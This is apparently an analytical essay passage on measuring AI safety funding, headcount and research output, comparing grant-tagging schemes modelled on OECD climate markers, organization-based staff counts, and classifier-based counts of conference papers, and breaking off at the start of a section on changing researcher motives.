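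None of these rows shows what would have happened without the funder. If the company would have paid for everything, the funder's motive made no difference to the research. If the company joined only because someone else was paying most of the cost, the whole $1 million depended on the funder. The second possibility is realistic. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source, so $1 from another donor can unlock about $1 from Good Ventures. SFF's matching pledges are also meant to attract other donors.

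### How aid donors tag climate money

Governments that give foreign aid have the same difficulty with mixed purposes. A new water system might serve a growing town and also protect it against drought, and donors want to know how much of the cost to count as climate finance. Since around 2000 they have used the Rio markers, which are named after three environmental treaties.

The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) explains how the markers work. (The OECD is an organization of mostly rich countries that collects statistics on aid.) The donor scores each project on every environmental objective.

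- A score of 2 means that the objective is a principal one. Without it, the donor would not have funded the project.
- A score of 1 means that the objective is significant. The project has other main goals, but the donor shaped or adjusted it to serve this one too.
- A score of 0 means that someone checked the project and found that it didn't target the objective in any significant way.
- An empty field means that nobody has checked.

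An objective scores as principal if the project would not have gone ahead without it, although a project can have more than one principal objective. For the significant score, the OECD suggests asking whether the project would have had the same design without the objective. Counts of AI safety money could use that distinction. If an AI company would have tested its model anyway, but its staff's fear of extinction led it to add a test for whether the model resists being switched off, existential risk would be a significant objective of the work and not a principal one.

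Donors must score a project by its stated purpose, not its effects. In one of the OECD's examples, a project gets the marker because it prepares a health system for diseases that climate change is making more common. A project that improves treatment of the same diseases without mentioning climate change does not get it. When several donors pay into one fund, each should explain in its own documents why it contributed. Under that rule, Open Philanthropy's share of the NSF program would get a marker, but the government's share would not.

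The markers are much worse at measuring amounts because, as the OECD warns, a score applies to the whole project, including the parts that have little to do with climate. Yet in a 2022 survey, 18 of 23 respondents based their climate finance reports to the United Nations on the markers, according to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*. Some donors count only a percentage of a project's value when climate is a "significant" objective rather than the main one, but they have to choose the percentage themselves. This is the same problem as deciding whether to weight a minor motive at 0.2 or 0.4.

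### What the audits found

In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues rechecked all 5,200 projects that donors had marked in 2012 as helping countries adapt to climate change. They concluded that the lack of independent quality control made the adaptation data "almost entirely unreliable".

The aid charity CARE and partner organizations later examined 112 climate adaptation projects from 25 donors and found that donors had overstated the funding by 42%, according to Eco-Business' *Rich nations ‘hugely exaggerate’ climate adaptation funding for developing nations*. CARE's *Developed nations hugely exaggerate climate adaptation finance for Global South* puts the true total for 2018 at $9.8 billion, compared with the official figure of $16.8 billion. The 42% therefore seems to be the share of reported money that shouldn't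 have counted. The official figure is about 71% higher than CARE's total.

Some of the projects seem to have had little connection with adaptation. Examples in CARE's *Climate Adaptation Finance* (2021) include a bridge to relieve traffic in Hanoi and a disaster loan that the Philippines used to repay other loans. Other projects did help with adaptation, but the donors exaggerated how much of the cost was for that purpose.

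CARE campaigns for more climate aid, so it has a reason to look for exaggeration. The 112 projects it sampled also made up 13% of all adaptation finance from 2013 to 2017, so they must have been much larger than average, and smaller projects might have had a different error rate. But Weikmans and colleagues checked every project from a whole year and were at least as critical.

### Tagging AI safety grants

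The most useful idea to borrow is tagging each grant instead of each funder. The OpenAI Foundation could then be counted in part, and SFF's biosecurity grants would not need to be subtracted afterwards. Keeping a tag of 0 separate from an empty field would also help, because a missing tag shouldn't count as evidence that existential risk played no part.

Suppose a funder makes $100 million in AI grants. Existential risk is a principal objective for $40 million and a significant one for $30 million. Another $10 million doesn't target it, and nobody has assessed the remaining $20 million. Counting the principal and significant grants at full value gives $70 million. The real figure could be as low as about $40 million if significant objectives deserve almost no weight and none of the unassessed grants target existential risk. It could be as high as $90 million if significant objectives deserve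 full weight and existential risk is a principal objective of all the unassessed grants. Publishing the four amounts would be better than publishing a single total.

The tags would depend on what people write in grant documents, so they could include too many grants or too few. Coefficient Giving's call for new AI safety organizations automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, which gives applicants an incentive to say the right things, as Ngo worried. The tag should therefore describe the funder's motives rather than the applicant's. Taggers would also have to decide whether the word "catastrophic" is enough to count a grant. If they accepted only documents that mention extinction or permanent ruin, they would miss many grants from funders who have those outcomes in mind.

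Outsiders should recheck a random sample of grants, weighted toward larger ones. The aid audits suggest that rechecking matters more than the wording of the scores, since donors had detailed definitions and still tagged a traffic bridge as climate aid. Philanthropic funders probably have less reason to exaggerate than governments do. Rich countries had promised $100 billion a year in climate finance, and no AI safety funder has to meet a target like that. The errors in Coefficient Giving's public database mostly make its AI giving look too small. AI companies are more like the aid donors because they need to reassure customers and regulators, and outsiders can't see their safety budgets.

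## What organizations say they are for

Most published estimates of how many people work on AI safety start from a list of organizations. The person counting looks for every organization whose stated purpose seems to fit, estimates how many people at each one do the relevant work, and adds up the estimates. This takes much less effort than a survey, because organizations usually publish what they are for and who works for them.

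Anyone counting researchers has to judge which organizations to list and which of their staff to count. An institute that studies biased hiring software might belong on a list of AI safety organizations but not on a list of organizations that try to prevent extinction. Someone who lists Anthropic also has to decide whether to count its whole staff or only its safety researchers.

### Hilton's estimate of 2023

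Hilton's figure of 400 FTEs, published in January 2023, is a good example because he explained how he got it. He wanted to count people who work directly on reducing existential risk from AI, and he followed four main rules.

- Only time spent on work that seems related to existential risk counts.
- Researchers, engineers and other staff count if they work directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. Engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use do not.
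- People who are still training for this kind of work do not count.
- Indirect work does not count, such as building the effective altruism movement or making war between great powers less likely.

None of these rules mentions motives, so an engineer who tests models for deception because she enjoys the puzzle adds a full FTE.

Hilton then made three estimates. For the first, he went through AI Watch, the database Leech had also used, and judged how many of the people listed at each organization did relevant work. For the second, he adapted Leech's model of academic research. For the third, he adjusted a count Stephen McAleese had made in 2022.

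| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's model | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work, 196 × 580 × 267 is about 30.4 million, and its cube root is about 312. The same calculation gives 107 for governance and strategy. Hilton published the total of 419 as "around 400", with about three quarters of it technical. An ordinary average would have given 458, because a single high estimate raises it more.

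His 90% interval runs from 200 to 1,000. It extends much further above 400 than below it because he assumed the estimates were roughly lognormal, so being wrong by a factor of two is about equally likely in either direction.

The total of 580 is probably so high because Leech's model includes relevant work scattered across university departments. Without that model, the total would be about 340. The count therefore depends heavily on whether to include academics outside safety organizations, which can't be settled by studying the organizations more closely.

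Hilton also published an estimate of about 800 people in complementary roles, such as support staff. Its 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so he had little idea of the true number.

Hilton was frank about all this. He spent about two days on the estimate and thought more work wouldn't change anybody's decisions, since the problem is badly neglected whether 300 or 400 FTEs work on it. That seems right for his purpose, but the number is too rough for measuring trends. 80,000 Hours gave the figure as 300 FTEs until December 2022, when Hilton's improved estimate raised it to 400. Anyone comparing the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the field had grown by a third within weeks.

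### McAleese's lists of 2025

In September 2025, McAleese published new lists. He estimated that about 600 FTEs at roughly 70 organizations worked on technical AI safety, and about 500 FTEs at nearly 50 organizations did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

McAleese found the organizations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and settled on a number he described as an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that the research organization Apart was on the list twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese agreed this was a mistake.

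The most important criticism came from an academic who works on technical safety. He argued that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organizations. He wrote that many researchers work mostly or entirely on safety without using that label or belonging to such an organization. The count also includes some employees of these organizations who do other work, but he expected the omitted researchers to outnumber them. McAleese agreed with him about what the count had measured.

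Some evidence supports the critic's view. One online tracker checked the full text of about 2,300 safety papers and could connect only about 600 to a safety organization or funder on its list. The real share must be somewhat higher, since not every paper names its funders, but a count that starts from organizations could easily miss most of the people who write safety papers.

Another reader was surprised by how few researchers McAleese counted at the big companies. His technical list gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. He counted teams that seemed to work full-time on safety or interpretability, and admitted that this would miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

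A later, much higher count came from Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, who asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The firm found 373 people, 119 of them at Anthropic, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her March 2026 column. Replacing the 85 technical FTEs on McAleese's list with these 373 would raise his technical total from about 600 to nearly 900.

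Some of the gap comes from hiring in the months between the two counts, and some from definitions. Glass.ai deliberately searched widely, counting temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward, and work on keeping chatbots from triggering psychosis in users. Even so, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all complained that the numbers were too low, though none of them offered a better figure.

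McAleese's non-technical list has the opposite problem. He counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a broad research center on AI and its ethics. A researcher who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very advanced AI, which would reduce the count to about 6. The same researcher expected similar errors for other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, listed at 15. The largest entry, at 50, is the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law and so deals with much more than catastrophes.

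### Filling in the past

McAleese also graphed the field's growth. Because he didn't have staff numbers for earlier years, he assumed that every organization had been the same size since its founding. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010, so his graph shows 30 safety researchers there that year.

Only five entries on McAleese's technical list go back to 2015 or earlier. They total 56 FTEs, more than half of them at DeepMind. One reader who had been around in 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI then, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The total jumps to 108 in 2016 because five more entries appear that year at full size.

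In 2022 he had assumed instead that an organization starts with one person and grows steadily to its current size, which would give DeepMind about 11 FTEs in 2015. That assumption is more realistic for most organizations, but it fails for one that hires quickly and then stops.

Projecting current staff backwards overstates headcount in the early years and understates growth, so the 21% annual growth that McAleese calculated for technical FTEs is probably too low. His technical list may also omit organizations that closed years ago and left little behind, which would overstate growth. It includes only three entries that had closed by 2025.

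Comparing the totals he published in 2022 and 2025 avoids back-projection, but those totals come from different lists. The middle column of the table adds up everything on his 2025 lists that already existed in 2022, using 2025 sizes.

| | Published in 2022 | 2022, from the 2025 lists | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | about 400 | 600 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | about 290 | 500 |
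| Total | 400 | about 690 | 1,100 |

The field almost tripled in three years according to the published totals, but grew by about 60% according to the 2025 lists. The true growth is probably in between, because the 400 leaves out organizations that McAleese hadn't found yet and the 690 doesn't account for any hiring since 2022. The gap is widest for non-technical work, where most of the apparent fivefold growth could come from a longer list.

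### Figures from 2026

80,000 Hours has since replaced the article containing Hilton's estimate with one on power-seeking AI, as Zershaaneh, who works there, announced on the EA Forum. Its newer guess, a few thousand, is in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which also cites the total of 1,100 but suggests that this may be too low because it covers only organizations that explicitly call their work AI safety.

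80,000 Hours describes the 1,100 as people working on existential risks from AI, but McAleese counted people at AI safety organizations. When a reader asked him which risks he meant, he mentioned misuse and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, as well as misalignment. Some of the 1,100 may never have thought much about extinction. The relabeling is understandable because the two groups overlap heavily, but it makes it sound as if people were counted by their motives when they were counted by where they work.

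Other people close to the field give similar figures. Ryan Kidd, who runs the AI safety research training program MATS, has put the field at 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands. Todd based this on knowing the organizations, and said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer, unpublished estimates.

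These three estimates are not separate confirmations, because Todd helped found 80,000 Hours and Kidd's program shared its data on organizations with McAleese. None of the three published a list that an outsider could check. They may well be right, since people inside a small field often have a good sense of its size, but a range of 2,000 to 4,000 is hardly more precise than Hilton's interval.

A better count may come from MATS, which paid a contractor in spring 2026 to find every organization working on AI safety and estimate its staff and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's account of the work, says that MATS was expected to publish the results later that year. It also describes several difficulties that would affect any such count.

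- The same person can appear at several organizations. One funder had a senior position at four of them.
- Many organizations work on AI only part of the time. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, spends an estimated 10–25% of its money and effort on people who work on AI risk.
- A great many websites announce an important mission, ask for support and show no sign of any further activity.
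- Contractors don't show up on team pages. The person doing the counting was a contractor, and so wasn't in the count.

Hilton's rule about trainees also matters more now. Technical research fellowships in AI safety expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If each fellow spends three months in a program, they add 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as McAleese's technical total for 2025. Hilton would exclude all of them, but someone who wants to know how many people are motivated by existential risk might include them, since many are already doing research.

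### Safety companies and ordinary universities

Anthropic is the extreme case of an organization whose mission describes only part of its work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, traces the company's founding to a belief that OpenAI was too relaxed about existential risk, and reports that it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026. Some of its employees must therefore work on building, selling and supporting products.

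Counting all 2,000 Anthropic employees on the basis of the company's mission would give a higher total than McAleese found in the entire field. Glass.ai counted 119 people, about 6% of the staff. Anthropic replied that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. It may have a point, since an engineer who protects a powerful model from theft is arguably doing safety work without being on a safety team. But Anthropic benefits from a high count and is the only party that could publish an accurate one.

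The contractor who worked for MATS estimated that Safe Superintelligence, the company that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had 50 employees and had raised $3 billion. The contractor found that its entire public output was a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. All 50 employees belong in the count if it goes by the company's name and mission, but outsiders can't tell how many of them work on safety.

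Counting by mission causes the opposite error at universities and governments, which have neutral missions but employ some researchers who are very worried about extinction. Suppose an AI company with a safety mission has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 do safety research, and existential risk is one reason 70 of those 100 do it. A university has no such mission, but 20 of its computer scientists do safety research because of existential risk. Together, the two organizations have 90 safety researchers motivated by existential risk.

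| Who counts | Total | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at organizations with a safety mission | 1,000 | 930 | 20 |
| Safety researchers at organizations with a safety mission | 100 | 30 | 20 |

Estimating the number of relevant staff, as Hilton and McAleese did, removes most of the people who don't belong in the count. It still misses the 20 at the university, because their employer isn't on the list. The total of 100 is close to 90 only because the two errors partly cancel out, and they might not in a field with more academics.

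McAleese dealt with this by listing more than a dozen university research groups separately, usually under the professor's name. This helps, but only for professors he had heard of or could find by searching for AI safety. Those are likely to be the ones with ties to the existing community, so a count meant to be based on organizations' missions is partly based on membership in that community.

Researchers who study the literature also use lists of organizations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected its AI safety papers partly from a list of 35 labs. The list includes the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small nonprofit, as well as Meta and Google Research, which publish on almost everything in AI. An affiliation with the nonprofit is decent evidence that a paper is about safety, but an affiliation with Meta is almost none, so someone has to read the paper to find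 out.

### When the mission changes

Organizations also rewrite their missions, which doesn't immediately change what their staff believe. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech, but Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, said the institute's work wouldn't change.

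Later that year, the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A count of organizations with "safety" in their names would have missed both institutes. McAleese sensibly kept them on his lists, where they have 85 FTEs between them, 75 of them at the British institute. The alignment research that the British institute funds is much closer to the old worries about extinction than the word "security" suggests.

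OpenAI has revised its mission statement too, deleting the word "safely", according to Mint. In 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power for safety research. Within a year the team no longer existed and its two leaders had left.

Of these changes, the deleted word is the weakest evidence about researchers. An engineer who tested models for deception before the edit could keep doing so afterwards, for the same reasons. Breaking up a team is stronger evidence because it changes what people work on, but it still doesn't show how many researchers the field lost. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, continued to work on alignment at Anthropic.

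Ought was a nonprofit that did alignment research and wanted to "scale up good reasoning". In September 2023 it turned its main product, a research assistant called Elicit, into a separate for-profit company, and most of the staff moved there. Someone counting researchers at alignment nonprofits would record that Ought had lost most of them. A friend of Elicit's founders argued that Ought's donors were probably pleased, because a tool that helps people reason better still serves the original goal. If the staff agree, their reasons for working may not have changed, although their new employer sells software.

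## What the research is about

Counting papers by subject avoids some of these problems, because a paper's subject doesn't depend on what its authors' employer calls itself. The person counting collects papers, decides which topics belong to AI safety, and sorts each paper by its title and abstract. Keyword searches do this badly because some words have more than one meaning. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, give the example of "alignment", which can also mean lining up two images. Language models handle such words better and can sort tens of thousands of papers cheaply.

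Abstracts describe research but rarely explain why the researchers did it. Silva and Oduro identified 2,182 safety papers, and 37% of them don't describe any harm in the abstract. Someone could have written such a paper because they fear extinction, enjoy puzzles, or need a publication to graduate.

Reading more than the abstract doesn't always reveal the motive for the research. In an online discussion of academic safety research, one person who had spent about two hours on professors' papers and websites found the work fairly quick to summarize but the motives hard to work out. Another participant thought that a paper often comes from a mix of an interesting technical problem, a particular student's interests and some thoughts about safety, which outsiders can't easily separate.

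### The AI Safety Research Tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) describes the AI Safety Research Tracker, the most detailed recent count by subject. The tracker covers all 55,794 main papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general work on capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

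| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share jumped most between 2023 and 2024, and there are two obvious explanations. ChatGPT had given researchers a new kind of system to study, and prominent scientists had begun to warn publicly about extinction. ChatGPT would attract people with all sorts of motives, while the warnings would mostly attract people motivated by existential risk. The number of papers doesn't show how much each contributed.

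Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are on four topics: interpretability (657 papers), training models to behave as intended (457), resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298), and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Topics closer to the old worries are rare. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, 9 on control (preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it), and 5 on models that researchers deliberately misaligned to study them.

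The makers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but didn't because they found that language models are bad at this and that even people's judgements can conflict.

Someone could instead count only the topics that seem most relevant, but the total would depend heavily on which topics they chose. Dangerous capabilities, deception, the theory of agents, control, deliberately misaligned models and biological risk account for 133 papers, or 6% of the safety class. Adding scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them, raises the total to 297, or 13%.

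### Two indicators, one set of papers

The team then searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of safety organizations, training programs and funders. For each match, a language model checked whether an author worked for the organization, thanked it or only mentioned it.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to an organization or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The makers couldn't retrieve the text of another 45. Someone who counts the 2026 papers by subject will therefore find more than six times as many as someone who counts them by organization and funder.

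Nine papers are too few for the 2019 share to mean much, but about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a tie. That implies a share of about a third before 2026, compared with 16% in 2026. Research with no known tie has clearly grown faster, accounting for 800 of the 945 papers added to the yearly total.

At least 150 papers have ties. The makers looked only for names on their own list, and only on a paper's first page and in the first part of its acknowledgments, so they could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. They estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise 150 to about 167, still leaving the subject count almost six times as large. Gaps in the list could matter more. If new safety organizations have appeared since the makers drew it up, the measured share of papers with a tie would fall even if nothing else had changed.

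But some of the 150 papers with a tie may not have been motivated by existential risk, so 150 is not a lower bound on papers with that motive. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers from all years but led only 42 of them, and one co-author from DeepMind is little evidence of why the others did the work. Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, led 46 papers by the makers' count, but the makers deliberately used lenient rules for crediting institutes that aren't companies. The 150 also exclude papers by people who are motivated by existential risk but have no tie.

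The total could be about right even if many of the papers counted are the wrong ones. Suppose people motivated by existential risk wrote half of the 150 papers with ties and a tenth of the 804 without. They would have written about 155 papers, which is close to 150, but more than half of the 155 would be papers without a tie. I made up both rates, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The acknowledgments also name funders. Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 papers (about 5% of the safety papers), the Long-Term Future Fund in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy was the largest of these funders, but acknowledgments are a poor guide to how much the others gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about seven times as much for AI safety in 2023 as the Long-Term Future Fund, but it isn't among the funders credited most often. It may be missing from the list of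 names, or researchers may not think to thank a fund that supports their whole organization.

Riedel and Deibel (2020) had the same difficulty when compiling *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of research on the safety of "transformative AI". BERI, an organization that supports researchers, doesn't require them to acknowledge its help, so Riedel and Deibel warned that the papers they had linked to BERI represented only part of its impact.

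### How the definition moves the total

Others have used much broader definitions. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research around the world, trained a model to recognize articles broadly related to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. Roytburg and Miller also used a broad definition in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, while Silva and Oduro used a narrow one.

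| Classification | Where the papers come from | Safety papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research in general, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

The broadest definition has the lowest share because the rows cover different publications and years, and safety research was much rarer before 2024. From 2019 to 2023, the tracker found only 215 safety papers, 0.9% of the papers it covered. ETO's total is about 200 times as large, although it includes one more year. Judging by its figures, ETO searched about 100 times as many papers as the tracker did for those years and found safety research about twice as often, so the wider search explains most of the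 gap.

Comparing two classifications of the same papers shows much more clearly how much the definition matters. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers from their own collection with papers that Roytburg and Miller had already classified. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% (about 510) as safety, 31% as reliability, 10% as ethics and 32% as general machine learning.

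The two teams differ mainly in how they treat research on robustness and explanation. Roytburg and Miller first searched for 114 safety terms, some as general as "testing" and "validation". In a trial, this step wrongly accepted 41% of the papers that weren't about safety. They therefore had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check every match, but they instructed it to count robustness and interpretability in general as safety. Papers that passed this check and matched none of their ethics terms went into the pure safety group.

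Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it in their policies for deciding which risks to act on. They usually count research on making image classifiers harder to fool as reliability, but they count the same research on chatbots as safety.

They also gave each paper a "motivation" score, which measures how central safety is to the paper rather than why the researchers wrote it. A paper scores 1 if safety is a side note, 2 if it is one of two equal goals and 3 if it is the main goal. A paper entirely about deceptive models would score 3 even if the student who wrote it cared only about graduating. Even this limited judgement was hard to make consistently. Two language models made the same decision about whether to keep a paper 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be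 chance, since most papers passed.

Silva and Oduro found that 6.4% of papers in 2025 were about safety, close to the tracker's 6.1%. I wouldn't treat this as strong confirmation. The two projects used models from the same company and sorted papers into almost identical classes, so they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

The choice of publications can also favor some motives over others. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh restricted their 383 papers to peer-reviewed research. Their follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, kept the same criteria for what counts as safety but added papers from 35 labs and researchers, including preprints, because new safety research often comes out as preprints and blog posts. The follow-up covered 1,780 papers. The tracker's makers likewise warn that a large part of safety work doesn't appear at conferences. Since many people with the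 existential-risk motive write on forums, counts based on conferences probably understate their share of the research.

### Krueger's objection

In 2023, David Krueger objected that much of the work left out of counts of the field is "technically indistinguishable" from the work included. If he is right, someone estimating how neglected a technical problem is should ignore the difference between 954 papers and 150.

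However, the objection is a problem for anyone counting research by motive. If two papers are technically indistinguishable, their subject can't show that only one was motivated by fear of extinction. Ngo's definition of alignment research has the same limitation because it is based on content.

One reply is that people's intentions influence which problems they solve, even if a single paper doesn't reveal what those intentions are. Shlegeris relied on a similar idea when he argued that alignment needs focused attention. Two students might publish nearly identical papers on reading a language model's internal states. If one wants to catch models that deceive people, she might spend the next year testing her method on models she has trained to lie. If the other wants a job, he might spend that year applying his method to image generators because reviewers had asked about them. Krueger would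 be right about their first papers, but their later papers would be easy to tell apart.

The tracker's public data, which include each paper's topic and its ties to safety organizations, could help test this reply. If intentions affect what gets studied, papers with those ties should be more common in topics such as deception and control than in topics that also interest companies and ordinary academics. The totals fit the reply so far, since deception, control and deliberately misaligned models account for only 48 of 2,328 papers. But people who work on those topics may publish elsewhere.

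### Interpretability

Interpretability is the largest topic in both the tracker and Silva and Oduro's classification. A reader can separate some of this work by content alone. For example, giving a rejected loan applicant a reason she can understand is a different problem from finding out how a network stores facts. Silva and Oduro count explanations for affected people as ethics, and general insights into how models represent things or reason as safety. Of 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as explainability, Silva and Oduro put only 19% in safety.

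Krueger's objection is much stronger for papers on how networks work internally. General insights count under Silva and Oduro's rule even if they come from toy models, so Olah's papers would qualify regardless of his motives.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, also gives the reply some support. The database's creator, a former quantitative trader, started from about 350 safety papers, collected every paper that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those that seemed to be about safety. The creator concluded that most were written by people playing "the university/academic game", and remarked that language models offer an enormous number of fun projects.

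That conclusion is a guess about motives, because Claude read the papers and nobody asked the people who wrote them. The remark about fun projects is more useful. If there are far more interesting puzzles than researchers, curiosity alone is unlikely to lead many researchers to the few puzzles that matter most for survival.

### Adversarial robustness

Someone can fool an image classifier by changing a photograph so slightly that people don't notice. Research on resisting such attacks is called adversarial robustness, and in the tracker it was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. It was also the subject of an argument about Riedel and Deibel's database.

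Riedel and Deibel wanted to include only papers motivated by the safety of transformative AI. Including every relevant paper would have let in far too many, and requiring an explicit mention of transformative AI would have excluded researchers whose colleagues found such talk too weird. So they used something close to the but-for rule, leaving out a paper if people would probably have written it without concern about transformative AI. They acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement.

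A researcher who had worked on robustness objected that the results favored certain organizations. The database included a robustness paper called AugMix but left out a paper from the same year, by the same first author, that had four times as many citations. The main difference was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind. The database also included DeepMind's papers on proving that a network resists attack but left out university papers on almost identical topics, including one that some of the DeepMind papers followed up on.

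Riedel replied that most of the DeepMind papers should probably be excluded too, since people would have done such research anyway. The critic thought that standard would exclude most of the papers from DeepMind and from CHAI, a safety center at Berkeley. He also warned that judging papers by motivation can mean relying on an organization's brand.

To show the problem, he imagined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doing the same kind of work and attracting little interest from academics. He expected the database would have included the institute's papers, even though the university researchers had achieved more by drawing many others into the problem. Riedel thought this possible, partly because the institute would have explained in its papers how the work was linked to advanced AI. That explanation might help a non-expert see a real connection, or mislead them into seeing one that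 wasn't there.

Riedel had already explained that "motivation" in the database meant that a topic was unusually likely to lead to results about the safety of transformative AI, regardless of the researcher's altruism. So the database sorted papers by subject rather than motive, though the names of organizations also had an unintended influence. Krueger's objection clearly succeeds in this case, because an expert in the topic couldn't find a technical difference between the included and excluded papers.

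### Training from human feedback

People find it very hard to write down exactly what they want a machine to do, and training from human feedback began partly as an answer to this safety problem. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has given the example of a cleaning robot whose only goal is to reduce dust. It might throw out valuable objects because they are dusty, or rip open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside.

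In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system without writing down its goal. Two members of the team, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before. The training method has three steps.

1. People watch pairs of short clips of the system's behavior and choose the better clip in each pair.
2. A second model learns to predict their choices.
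3. The system trains to behave in ways that the second model rates highly.

With about 900 comparisons, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, something that would have been hard to specify in code.

In early 2022, OpenAI reported that it had used the same method, training with human feedback, to make GPT-3 better at following instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though the original was more than 100 times as large. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human feedback, and the method soon became standard for commercial chatbots.

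People who map the field still treat this method as safety research. *Technical AI Safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a researcher at CHAI, lists it first among the ways of teaching models human-aligned objectives. It was also part of the largest category of safety papers from AI companies in Delaney and colleagues' study. But a company has reason to improve a method that makes its chatbot more helpful, even if nobody there worries about extinction.

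Both sides of the argument can cite this case. In 2017, people concerned about advanced AI chose to work on human feedback years before a popular product needed it, as the reply to Krueger would predict. But Garfinkel's robot example suggests that companies would have needed some such method eventually, because nobody would buy a robot that destroyed the furniture. Concern about safety may therefore have affected when the method was developed more than whether it was.

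A paper's date also affects how well its subject indicates the team's motives. In 2017, a paper on training from human feedback was decent evidence that someone on the team was worried about advanced AI, but so many people now have commercial or academic reasons to write one that a 2026 paper is much weaker evidence.

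## Researchers whose motives change

A researcher who began working on human feedback in 2017 because she feared extinction may still work on it in 2026 because she is good at it and the pay is excellent. Existential risk was her entry motive (why she began AI safety work) but is not her current motive (why she does it now).

Forecasters testing Shlegeris's argument need to know researchers' current motives, since this researcher would now continue the work even without fearing extinction. People who recruit for the field want to know whether arguments about extinction bring anyone in, so they need to know why researchers first joined.

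Entry motives also help explain the field's size. Without her fear in 2017, the researcher might have gone into finance, so even her work in 2026 depends on a motive she no longer has. The but-for rule can therefore give opposite answers about her, depending on whether one imagines removing the fear in 2017 or in 2026. A count of old papers should instead use the motives people had when they wrote them.

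### Becoming concerned

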